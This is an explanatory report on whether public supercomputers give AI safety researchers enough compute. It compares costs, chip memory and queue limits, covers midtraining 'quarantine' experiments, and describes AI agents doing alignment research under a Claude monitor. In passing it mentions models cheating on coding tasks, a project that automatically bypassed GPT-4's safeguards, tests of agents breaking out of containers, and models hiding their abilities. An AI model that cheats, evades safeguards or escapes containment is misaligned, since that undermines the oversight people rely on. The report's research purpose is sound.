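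A run would take a little over three days on the team's 256 chips. They priced it at $35,000, assuming $1.75 per GPU-hour, but it would be about $80,000 at the Lambda price. The three main versions they trained from scratch would have taken 60,000 GPU-hours. They avoided most of a fourth run by reusing a model from an earlier study for the unfiltered version.

One of their results could greatly reduce the compute that later experiments need. They trained the finished unfiltered model on one billion more tokens, half of them from the alignment documents. It then chose the misaligned action 1% of the time before post-training and 15% after, close to the 13% for the model that had seen such documents throughout training. One billion tokens is 1/550 of the full run, or about 36 GPU-hours.

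### Midtraining as a cheaper experiment

Several of the same researchers worked on the midtraining study by O'Brien and colleagues. Developers often have training data that teaches a useful skill along with a bad habit, and the team wanted a model to keep the skill without the habit. Their main experiment used a base model from Nvidia with 120 billion parameters and had four steps:

1. Train the model on 600 million tokens. Half come from documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a special "quarantine" mode, which an invented token marks. The other half is text the model has already seen, so that it doesn't forget what it knows.
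2. Train it on 200,000 ordinary conversations so that it can act as a chatbot.
3. Fine-tune it on 18,447 examples of risky medical, financial and sports advice, with an instruction that puts it in quarantine mode. In some versions the advice also has a harmless feature, such as being in German or Shakespearean English.
4. Test it without the marker.

The model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same instruction but no quarantine documents. On broader tests of misalignment the rates were 17% and 41%. The German and the Shakespearean style carried over to the tests, as the researchers had hoped.

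But a much simpler method worked at least as well. When the team skipped the documents and told the model during fine-tuning that it was a harmful assistant, it later gave risky advice less often and did about as well on the broader tests. The quarantine was also incomplete, since telling the model in plain English that it was in "quarantine mode" raised the rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%. The quarantine method didn't work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results at 550 billion. Adding documents didn't reliably help, and with six times as many, the model gave risky advice more often.

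Each run at 120 billion parameters took about 690 GPU-hours, or 11 hours on 64 chips. The compute for one alignment pretraining run would cover 29 of these runs. The model here has 17 times as many parameters, but each run uses less than a billion tokens instead of 550 billion. The team needed so few because it started from a base model that Nvidia had already paid to pretrain and then released, but this meant the team could not choose the pretraining data.

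### What the awards would buy

The next table shows how much work the largest award on each of four public routes could support, measured in whole projects like *Latent Introspection*, midtraining runs at 120 billion parameters, and pretraining runs at 6.9 billion.

| Route | GPU-hours | Internals projects | Midtraining runs | Pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Gateway | 10,000 | 16 | 14 | Half of one |
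| EU Fast Lane | 50,000 | 83 | 72 | 2 |
| UK Innovator | 150,000 | 250 | 217 | 7 |
| UK AI Open Access | 1.4 million | 2,333 | 2,028 | 70 |

A Gateway award is big enough for most of the experiments described here. O'Brien and colleagues made seven main sets of documents, and training one 120-billion-parameter model on each set would take about 4,800 GPU-hours in total, so one award would cover all seven twice. It wouldn't cover a pretraining run. The UK's Rapid Access route, with 20,000 GPU-hours, would cover only one, with no second run for comparison.

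Comparing four pretrained versions takes 80,000 GPU-hours. An Innovator award could cover that plus three failed runs, but that route is closed, so a British team would have to wait for another large call.

More reliable results would cost considerably more:

| Pretraining experiment | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Four versions, one seed each | 4 | 80,000 |
| Four versions, five seeds each | 20 | 400,000 |
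| Four versions of a model ten times larger, same amount of text | 4 | 800,000 |
| The same with five seeds each | 20 | 4 million |
| Four versions of a model ten times larger, ten times as much text | 4 | 8 million |

Five seeds would be normal in work that needs less compute. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on coding problems that it could cheat on, with four or five runs per condition to allow for variation. In O'Brien and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, otherwise identical runs began to misbehave several hundred steps apart, and some never did. Two models trained on different samples of quarantine text, equal in size, also responded very differently. A team that ran each condition only once might have drawn the wrong conclusion.

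Pretraining may vary less, since Tice and colleagues cite evidence that it gives surprisingly similar results across seeds. If so, five seeds would be wasteful. A sensible compromise would be to train only the unfiltered and alignment versions, three times each. That would take 120,000 GPU-hours and show whether the difference after post-training replicates.

A model ten times larger would help with a different weakness, since it could probably manage longer tasks and the team could watch what it does. With the same text, each run would need ten times as many GPU-hours, or 200,000. That is probably too low, because splitting a large model across many chips wastes some of their time. By the same formula, the 120-billion-parameter midtraining runs used at most 25% of the chips' peak speed.

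Developers also usually train larger models on more text. With ten times as much text, a run would need 2 million GPU-hours, more than the largest AI Open Access award. The four versions together would need 8 million, which is that call's entire budget.

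## Can public machines run experiments on frontier models?

Safety researchers might want to train a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) from scratch, modify one with further training, or run one and study what it does. Public machines are much too small to train one. They have enough memory to modify or run a model with a trillion parameters, but researchers would need to download it first, and companies don't let people download their most capable models.

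### Training a frontier-scale model

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. That is about 22,000 times the size of one run in the alignment pretraining study. That study's reported cost implies that its runs achieved 32% of an H100's peak speed, which is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At the same efficiency, Grok 4 would take:

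5 × 10^26 / (0.32 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 440 million GPU-hours

Renting the chips would cost about $1.8 billion at the Lambda price. Isambard-AI would need a little over nine years, with every chip running nonstop on nothing else.

Companies can do such a run in weeks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, as the largest AI data centre by power in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was second, at 946 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

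Colossus 2 still has more computing capacity than New Carlisle, presumably because its chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI expected it to match the capacity of 1.1 million H100 chips in July 2026. The November figures in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) are consistent with this, putting Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Abilene site at a combined 2.1 million.

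The public machines are far smaller. STFC's *Isambard-AI* (2023), a set of planning-stage slides, puts that machine's operating power at about 5 MW. JUPITER draws 15.8 MW, according to TOP500's *JUPITER Booster*. The NSF's newest machine, Horizon, has 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, according to *Opening The Future of Science* (2026), an announcement from TACC, the Texas centre that runs it. A Blackwell is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, so Horizon's GPUs are equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. Schopf (2026) estimates Horizon's power at 13 MW, including racks of ordinary processors that arrive later.

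| Machine | H100-equivalents | Power | Time to train Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 5 MW | 9 years |
| Horizon | 10,000 | 13 MW | 5 years |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 16 MW | 2 years |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 946 MW | 17 days |

The five NAIRR pilot machines with H100-class chips have 1,360 of these chips in total and would need 37 years. Together, all these public machines have about 0.25% of the 15.8 million H100-equivalents that ITPro gives for the largest known AI data centres.

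These figures are rough. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and a company may divide a site among many jobs. But Colossus 2 has 46 times JUPITER's capacity, so errors of that size wouldn't change the conclusion. Also, no public operator would give one project a whole machine for years. If scientists got the full 26 million hours a year that the EU's ceiling might allow on JUPITER, training Grok 4 would take them 17 years.

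Grok 4 is also more than a year old, and no public estimates of training compute seem to exist for the closed models of 2026. The companies' clusters have grown a lot since Grok 4, so the largest training runs probably have too, but outsiders can't say by how much.

Researchers can still learn something about frontier training from smaller runs. A training run a thousandth the size of Grok 4's would take 440,000 GPU-hours, within the largest award under the UK's AI Open Access call. A team could train several models of increasing size and see whether a safety problem grows or shrinks. But the trend might not continue in larger models, and small models can't show problems that depend on abilities they lack, such as carrying out a plan over several days.

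### Fitting a trillion parameters into memory

Modifying or running an existing model takes far less computation than training one from scratch, so the main constraint is memory. Some of the largest open-weight models, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, have about one trillion parameters. The chips have to hold all of them in memory, because the model may use any of them for the next token.

People often store each parameter in one byte when running a model, so a trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). Each GPU in Isambard-AI has 96 GB of memory, and each node has four GPUs, according to *How Isambard works*, a guide from BriCS, the Bristol centre that operates the machine. The parameters alone would need 11 GPUs. In practice a team would use three nodes, or 12 GPUs, which leaves 152 GB for the data the model stores about the text it is processing. The team would want a fourth node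 for long conversations or many at once.

Full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, needs about 16 bytes for each:

- 2 for the parameter itself
- 2 for its gradient, the number that tells the training program which way to change it
- 4 for a more precise copy of the parameter
- 8 for two running averages of past gradients, which the usual training method keeps

That makes 16,000 GB, which would take 167 chips with 96 GB each. On JUPITER, only about 90 GB of each chip's memory is usable (von St. Vieth, 2025, *Jupiter State Of Matters*), so it would take 178 chips there.

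A team can use fewer GPUs by moving some of this data to CPU memory. An Isambard-AI node has about 844 GB of usable GPU and CPU memory combined, so 19 nodes (76 GPUs) would be enough. Training would be slower, because the GPUs would have to keep fetching data from the slower CPU memory.

LoRA, the method used in most of the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, saves much more memory. A large model consists mostly of matrices, which are grids of parameters. LoRA leaves each matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones. A matrix with 7,000 rows and 7,000 columns has 49 million parameters. For that matrix, LoRA might add one matrix of 7,000 by 16 and another of 16 by 7,000, which together have 224,000 parameters, or about 0.5% as many. Only these added parameters need gradients and running averages.

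Adding 0.5% to the whole model means adding 5 billion parameters. At 16 bytes each, they take up 80 GB, on top of the 1,000 GB for the frozen model.

The next table also includes Lux, a new Energy Department machine in Tennessee. It has over 4,000 AMD chips with 288 GB of memory each, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026).

| Task with a trillion-parameter model | Memory | 96 GB chips (Isambard-AI) | 288 GB chips (Lux) |
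|---|---|---|---|
| Run it at 1 byte per parameter | 1,000 GB | 11 | 4 |
| Run it at 2 bytes per parameter | 2,000 GB | 21 | 7 |
| LoRA at 1 byte per parameter | 1,080 GB | 12 | 4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 16,000 GB | 167 | 56 |

These are minimums, since training also needs room for intermediate results.

Isambard-AI and JUPITER could do all four tasks with a few per cent of their chips. The NAIRR pilot's machines are more limited. Bridges-2 and Anvil AI each have 80 H100s, with 6,400 GB of memory, and Expanse AI has 136, with about 10,900 GB. None of the three could fully fine-tune the model in GPU memory, even using every chip. Vista and DeltaAI could, but it would take 27% of Vista's 96 GB chips or 37% of DeltaAI's. LoRA would fit on all five machines.

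LoRA can't always replace full fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that LoRA causes a well-known effect in which a model picks up another model's traits from apparently unrelated data. A team that gets a worrying result with LoRA should ideally check it with full fine-tuning, at least on a smaller model.

### Networks, queues and time limits

Once the model fits, modifying it takes few GPU-hours. Kimi K2 activates only about 32 billion parameters for each token. Training it on 600 million tokens, the number O'Brien and colleagues used for their 120-billion-parameter model, would take 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 80 GPU-hours at 40% of peak throughput.

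A real run would take longer, because the chips have to exchange data and spend part of their time waiting for it. Each Isambard-AI node has four network links of 200 gigabits per second, according to University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer*, or 100 GB per second in total. Suppose a team fully fine-tunes the model on 45 nodes (180 GPUs), with 4 million tokens in each training step. The arithmetic for one step takes about 11 seconds. In a simple setup, each node keeps only a slice of the model, so it has to do three things over the network in every step:

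1. Fetch the rest of the parameters, about 2,000 GB, to process the text.
2. Fetch them again to work out the gradients.
3. Exchange a similar amount of gradient data.

This comes to 6,000 GB, which takes about 60 seconds to transfer. If the GPUs wait for all of it, a step takes 71 seconds, and the 150 steps take three hours and about 530 GPU-hours. Good engineers can avoid much of this wait by leaving the parameters where they are and sending the text between nodes. Even with the full wait, a Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours would cover the run 18 times.

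Other machines have the same bottleneck. Two chips in the same JUPITER node can exchange 150 GB per second in each direction, six times what each chip's network link can carry. Each Horizon node has two GPUs that share 800 gigabits per second of network capacity (Stanzione, 2026, *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility*). Each GPU therefore has twice the network capacity of one in Isambard-AI, but it is also 2.5 times as fast, so it could still spend a lot of time waiting for data.

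Getting 45 nodes at the same time may be harder than paying for them. A program called Slurm queues everyone's jobs and starts each one when enough nodes are free. A team that needs three nodes might get them quickly even on a busy day, while one that needs 45 may have to wait for several other jobs to finish.

Ordinary jobs on Isambard-AI can run for at most 24 hours, according to BriCS's *Job scheduling*. BriCS's reasons include fairness to other users and the need to install security updates. A three-hour fine-tuning run fits within the limit, but an alignment pretraining run, which took just over three days, would need at least four jobs. The team would have to save the model and reload it between jobs.

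Saving a trillion-parameter model during full fine-tuning takes about 12,000 GB, which covers the full-precision weights and the optimizer's two running averages. Each user gets about 5,500 GB of working storage, too little for one saved copy. The project's shared storage would hold 18 copies. BriCS doesn't back up any of this storage, so a team has to copy anything it wants to keep to another system before the project ends.

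Isambard-AI has a more convenient option for studying a model's internals, because BriCS reserves some nodes for interactive work, where a researcher types commands and sees the results at once. One person can use up to 16 GPUs for eight hours, enough to load a trillion-parameter model and spend a working day on it. BriCS counts each GPU-hour on these nodes as 1.5, so the day would use 192 GPU-hours of an award, worth about $770 at the Lambda price. A Gateway award would cover 52 such days.

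### Testing agents on a shared machine

Tests of AI agents are harder to run. Many of them run each task inside a Docker container, which packages all the software the task needs and isolates the agent from the rest of the system. Docker isn't available on Isambard-AI. BriCS recommends Apptainer, which can convert Docker containers, but the machine's ARM processors can't run software built for the more common x86 design. A team with hundreds of x86 containers would have to rebuild them or run the tasks elsewhere.

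Operators also hold users responsible for what their agents do. TACC's *Horizon User Guide* (2026) warns that users answer for any process an AI starts, and that its computing time comes out of their allocation. This rule is sensible for someone who uses an agent to write code, but awkward for a safety team testing whether an agent will break out of its container, because the agent would be on the same machine as other people's research. The team would need the operator's agreement and a section of the machine cut off from other users, and it might do better to rent a few isolated servers.

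Security will be stricter at the EU's gigafactories. EuroHPC JU requires operators to screen users, and a public oversight body must approve access agreements with foreign organisations that raise security concerns. The operators don't have to handle classified information, so a team testing whether a model could help design a weapon would have to use another machine if its government wanted to classify the results.

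### Why closed models stay out of reach

None of these machines can run GPT-6 or Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the parameters. The machines are probably large enough. The companies don't publish parameter counts, but at one byte per parameter, even a model with 10 trillion parameters would fit on 105 of Isambard-AI's chips, or 2% of the machine.

Outside researchers normally access a company's models by sending text to the company's servers and getting text back. This is enough to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, cheats on a task, or answers differently when it seems to recognize a test. Some companies also let customers fine-tune certain models, but the company chooses the method and keeps the fine-tuned model on its servers.

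Researchers can't study the inside of a model from its text alone. The researcher in the earlier example of true and false statements had to read and change the model's activations. She couldn't do that with a closed model, however many free GPU-hours she had, because the model runs on someone else's computers.

A company could allow experiments on its frontier model by copying it onto a public machine. This would be a large risk, because universities built these machines for many users to share, and anyone who stole the file could run the model without the company's safeguards. Access agreements can avoid this problem by giving outsiders deeper access on the company's own hardware, but then a public supercomputer adds little.

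### How well can open-weight models stand in?

For most experiments on a model's internals, outsiders have to use an open-weight model and hope that the results carry over to closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed models. This lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given level of benchmark performance and an open-weight model matching it.

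A four-month lag is short enough for open-weight models to be useful. If a form of deception appears once models reach a certain level of ability, researchers could study it in an open-weight model a few months after it appears in a closed one. Many questions also don't require the best model. For example, a method for finding false statements in a model's activations can be tried on any good language model. Open-weight models also need their safeguards tested in their own right, because anyone can misuse them.

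But benchmarks may understate the gap. Developers can train a model on material that resembles the tests, which raises its score more than its general ability. An average over many tests can also hide a longer lag in one area, such as carrying out long tasks without help. And the estimate compares publicly available models, while companies may have used their own models internally for months before release.

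The time research takes also makes the effective lag much longer. Suppose a team downloads the best open-weight model on the day it applies to NAIRR. It waits three months for a decision and spends six months on the work. By then its results are about a model roughly as capable as the closed models of 13 months earlier.

A more basic problem is that two models with the same scores may behave differently for reasons benchmarks don't measure. Developers differ in their training data and in how they make models refuse dangerous requests. An open-weight developer may also train its model on a closed model's answers. The open model could then give similar answers through a quite different process, and that process is what interpretability researchers want to study.

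The results O'Brien and colleagues got with their quarantine method at 120 billion parameters didn't hold up reliably at other model sizes. If a method can fail when the same team applies it to a larger open-weight model, we can't assume it works on a closed model with unknown training.

Whether open-weight models are enough depends on the research question. A team can learn a lot from them about how further training removes safeguards, especially if it finds the same pattern in several models from different developers. But to find out whether one company's new model is hiding its abilities, a team has to test that model.

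### Will the planned machines close the gap?

Governments plan to build much larger machines, but companies are expanding very quickly. The record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a twentyfold increase takes two and a half years. The UK government plans to expand AIRR twentyfold over about twice that time, from January 2025 to 2030.

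At twenty times the capacity of Isambard-AI, the expanded AIRR would have about 109,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now. It could train a model like Grok 4 in five and a half months if it did nothing else, but by then Grok 4 would be about five years old. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. Even if the largest site's capacity then doubled only once a year, it would reach about 15 million by the start of 2030, and AIRR would have 0.7% of that. Isambard-AI has 0.5% of Colossus 2's capacity today, so the UK would have spent £1 billion to remain about as far behind the largest site as it is now.

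The budget may not cover 109,000 H100-equivalents, either. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Colossus 2 will eventually cost $58 billion and have 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or about $32,000 each. At that price, the extra capacity for AIRR would cost $3.3 billion, around two and a half times the budget. Computing power should get cheaper, which would lower this cost.

The government could also reach a twentyfold increase more easily by counting lower-precision arithmetic. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* gives Isambard-AI's AI performance as 21 exaflops (21 × 10^18 FLOP per second), but that figure is for 8-bit arithmetic and is about four times the machine's peak in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Newer chips could raise the headline figure twentyfold while speeding up 16-bit training by less.

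EuroHPC JU expects each of the EU's gigafactories to cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. The smallest will begin at about the size of JUPITER. A large one, with the planned 100,000 H100-equivalents, could train Grok 4 in six months if it had no other customers. But public buyers will get only a small part of each site. At a price of €3 an hour, they would need more than three years of all the public time at all seven sites to train Grok 4 once.

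In the United States, the Energy Department's three largest machines together draw 93 MW, a tenth of what Colossus 2 can draw, based on figures in Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Lux, which opened in November 2026, adds roughly another 10,000 H100-equivalents. About half its time will go to the Genesis Mission, the department's AI-for-science effort, and the rest to AMD, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). Neither half is meant for safety research, though a safety team could argue that scientists need AI agents they can trust. A larger machine called Discovery is due in 2028.

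Horizon may be a better prospect for American safety researchers, because it is open to many fields and TACC expects it to be part of a future NAIRR. It opened to early users on 17 November 2026. TACC says its large allocations run from 125,000 to 500,000 service units over six months. If a service unit is an hour on one GPU node, the largest allocation is equivalent to about 2.5 million H100-hours, more than the largest award under the UK's AI Open Access call. But applicants must already have peer-reviewed research funding for the project. A university lab with an NSF grant would qualify, but a nonprofit funded by donations might not.

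Governments also have to compete with companies for parts. TOP500 (2026) reports that only 27 machines on the November 2026 list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers were new, the fewest ever. ITPro attributes this to shortages of memory and other components, which the large cloud companies are buying up. Five American companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

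Ellen Zegura of NSF expects her agency to be priced out of the very top end of computing, but she said at a public session that researchers need only be "in shooting distance" of it, according to FedScoop. Horizon has less than 1% of Colossus 2's capacity, so researchers are unlikely to be able to train frontier models on it.

Public machines come much closer to meeting the needs of researchers who modify and run frontier models than of those who train them. About 5,280 of Isambard-AI's chips are available for ordinary jobs, enough for 440 teams to each run a trillion-parameter model at once, or for 31 teams to each fully fine-tune one. If open-weight models grow to 10 trillion parameters, the same chips would be enough for 50 teams to run one or three to fine-tune one. A twentyfold expansion would raise the number of teams able to fine-tune a model of that size to about 65, so growth in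 Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) could matter a good deal to safety researchers even if Britain never trains a frontier model on it.

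## Is compute what safety research lacks?

Public compute helps safety research only if enough safety teams have the staff and experiments to use it. A shortage of compute clearly holds back teams that want to train large models. Most other safety experiments cost little to run compared with the pay of the people who design them, and public GPUs do not let researchers examine the internals of a closed model.

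### Signs of a shortage

Academic AI researchers have access to few GPUs. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 of them at 35 institutions in April 2024 about the hardware they could use for a project. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. About 85% had no budget for renting GPUs, 41% could not run a job across several servers, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower.

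One run of the alignment pretraining study would take nearly 14 months on four A100s. A group with that hardware can fine-tune small models and study their internals, but it can't find out how pretraining text shapes a model's behaviour. Only 17% of the respondents reported pretraining even models with under a billion parameters.

But the sample was small, and Khandelwal and colleagues recruited respondents through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so people unhappy with their hardware may have been more likely to answer. The results also cover academic AI researchers in general, not safety researchers specifically.

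Most of the evidence about safety in particular comes from people who give away or receive compute. The Center for AI Safety's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* describes a free cluster of 256 A100s for safety projects that would "otherwise be infeasible". Running nonstop, the cluster would supply the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100-hours a year, roughly safety's neutral share of all the federal machines in the NAIRR pilot. The Center for AI Safety says one project that used the cluster found an automatic way to bypass GPT-4's safeguards. According to the application form, the center is not accepting applications, and it serves mainly professors because its capacity is limited.

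O'Brien and colleagues likewise credit AISI's help for their midtraining experiments, but donors and recipients both have reasons to exaggerate the value of such help. A full cluster is better evidence of a shortage, because it means researchers wanted more computing time than the centre could give them.

Demand for public machines also far exceeds supply. British start-ups asked for more GPU-hours in three months than Isambard-AI could provide in a year, and NSF had to turn away 15 of the 50 projects that reviewers liked in NAIRR's first round. But neither figure shows how much of the demand came from safety researchers. People also ask for more of a free good than they would buy, so a long queue doesn't prove that every project in it badly needs the time.

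### Talent against compute

In 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked researchers more directly whether compute was what limited them. It published the survey results in 2023, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in more detail. CSET compiled a list of about 31,000 people in the United States who had published at leading AI venues or worked in AI companies, and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia.

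When asked about their project that had contributed most to their field, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. But nearly every project needs skilled people, so talent was bound to rate highly.

About 52% of respondents said that if the budget for their current project doubled, they would spend the extra money first on hiring researchers, programmers or engineers. Only about a fifth would buy compute first. Also, 43% said they had not rejected any project for lack of compute in the previous two years.

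About 76% of the survey's respondents had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute, and a smaller experiment may answer a less useful question. The heaviest users of compute were also the most worried about getting enough in future, and they were more likely to make it their top budget priority. An alignment pretraining team has more in common with those users than with the average respondent.

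CSET finished collecting responses about four months before ChatGPT came out, and the field has changed a great deal since. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT, rose from 2% of accepted papers at eight conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024. The median accepted paper on foundation models used only four GPUs, although one might expect compute to matter much more in this kind of work. Papers from better-equipped institutions tended to get more citations, but the number of GPUs correlated only modestly with citations.

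Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors about the hardware they used for 312 papers, but didn't ask what hardware they would have liked to use. Experiments that teams abandoned for lack of chips produced no papers, so the survey missed them. The median was four GPUs, which is also what the typical academic in the 2024 survey could get. This could mean that four GPUs are enough for most good questions, or that researchers choose questions to fit the four GPUs they have.

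Both explanations are probably partly true. The low satisfaction scores suggest that many researchers would run larger experiments if they could, while the CSET budget question suggests that most would hire someone first. Neither survey settles the question for safety researchers. The main fields in CSET's survey were computer vision, language, reinforcement learning, robotics and "other", and a safety researcher could have been in any of them.

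### What people cost

Comparing the prices of GPU time and labour gives a better idea of where compute is the main obstacle. Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The table applies that rate and Lambda's price of $3.99 per GPU-hour to work described earlier.

| Work | GPU-hours | Cost of renting chips | Researcher hours for the same money |
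|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a model notices planted concepts, whole project | 600 | $2,400 | 16 |
| One midtraining run with 120 billion parameters | 690 | $2,750 | 18 |
| Building and testing a benchmark for reward models, whole project | 55,000 | $219,000 | 1,460 |
| Pretraining four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model | 80,000 | $319,000 | 2,130 |

The chips for the first project cost as much as two days of a researcher's time. Free compute would hardly change whether such a project happens, although it could save a student with no budget from having to ask for $2,400. For the pretraining comparison, the chips cost as much as a researcher working full time for more than a year, so an allocation could determine whether anyone attempts it. PhD students cost much less than $150 an hour, so chips make up a larger share of a project's total cost at a university.

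Money for salaries doesn't immediately produce experienced people, either. Fellowships that train safety researchers turn away most applicants, so plenty of people want to do the work. The field may instead lack people who can choose a good question, supervise newcomers and get a large training run working. An award of only GPU-hours provides no money to hire or train them.

Free machines may therefore mostly help institutions that already have such people. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive ones, made up about 71% of users of US national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Because those universities also employ many of the country's researchers, this doesn't prove that everyone else lacked support, but it does show that making computing time free doesn't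 ensure it is spread evenly.

Some safety tests also need expensive materials. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that clients of EquiStamp, a testing company, want a harder benchmark of whether models can find and exploit unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, the same as the cost of 12,500 to 25,000 GPU-hours.

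Schmidt Sciences' description of its grant programme, *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, lists "substantial compute, multidisciplinary expertise, and time" as what the largest projects need. A team that has compute but neither the expertise nor the time will leave much of its allocation unused.

### What companies offer outside researchers

Many safety questions are about closed models, and companies control access to them. They most often offer paid access through an interface, sometimes with free credits. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), an NSF workshop report, points out that academics can pay to query models such as GPT-4 but can't get the models themselves, which limits the research they can do.

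Companies let a few outside groups test a model before its release. According to Axios, some testers now get days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection that limits how many requests they can send, so they can't run large evaluations in time. If the limit were 2 million tokens a minute, the deception study that needed 91.5 billion tokens would take about 32 days, and the model would probably be on sale by then. A supercomputer wouldn't speed this up, because the company's limit causes the delay.

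Companies also give access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side". A group might hesitate to publish embarrassing findings if it could lose access to the next model. Only the company can provide a model that is still in training, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, wants outsiders to test models at that stage because a misaligned model could do harm inside the company before its release.

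Researchers can get much further by working inside a company for a while. Chen and colleagues did their study during Anthropic's fellowship programme, and one of their experiments modified an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which nobody outside the company could have downloaded. They were able to publish their results, but the NSF workshop report warns that academics who use companies' internal computers can't always publish or share what they find.

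### Agents that do safety research

All of this assumes that people run the experiments. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published a study testing whether AI agents could do some of the work instead. Anthropic's earlier *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) introduced a study of agents working on how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic says such agents outperformed human researchers on this problem.

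The August study covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), jailbreaks and power seeking. For each, the researchers chose a small open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that showed the problem. Four agents first wrote a survey of published methods. Then five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours:

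1. Read the survey and the other agents' results, and choose a method to try.
2. Write a short paper describing the method before seeing any result.
3. Send the code to a monitor, also Claude, which rejects it if it uses test data or copies answers from a stronger model.
4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU.
5. Get a score from a separate evaluation program and share it with the other agents.

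The score measures how much of the distance to perfect behaviour the method covered on each benchmark:

share of gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

If a model gave honest answers 60% of the time and training raised this to 90%, the method closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this share across three to five benchmarks. The mean is zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them, so a method can't score well by improving on only one. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

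Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. All ten also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and they mostly carried over to conversations in which another AI model tried to provoke bad behaviour.

Twenty-eight human safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test an idea and improve it. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it.

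Anthropic's figures for deception make the difference between its agents and human researchers look larger than it was. The agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human method.

A second comparison is better evidence on whether people are the bottleneck. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so a human suggestion added little on these problems, which had good benchmarks.

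People still have to build the benchmarks, and the researchers checked about 25 examples and 25 model answers by hand before accepting each benchmark. A new or rare failure may have no benchmark. Agents may also do badly on research whose answers are hard to check, which includes some of the hardest questions in alignment.

The fixes may also have had harmful side effects that the evaluation missed. All ten models scored lower on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The program accepted these methods because its samples were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would last through a lot of further reinforcement learning.

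In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on the early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. With only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap after about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts. The version that Anthropic released closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 was optimising its score on the same kind of audit that produced these figures, so the two versions of Opus 4.8 may differ more in ordinary use.

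### Cheap labour makes compute scarcer

The August study needed very little compute. The agents proposed 1,601 methods. At half an hour each, training took about 800 GPU-hours, or 8% of a UK Gateway award. The evaluations took extra time.

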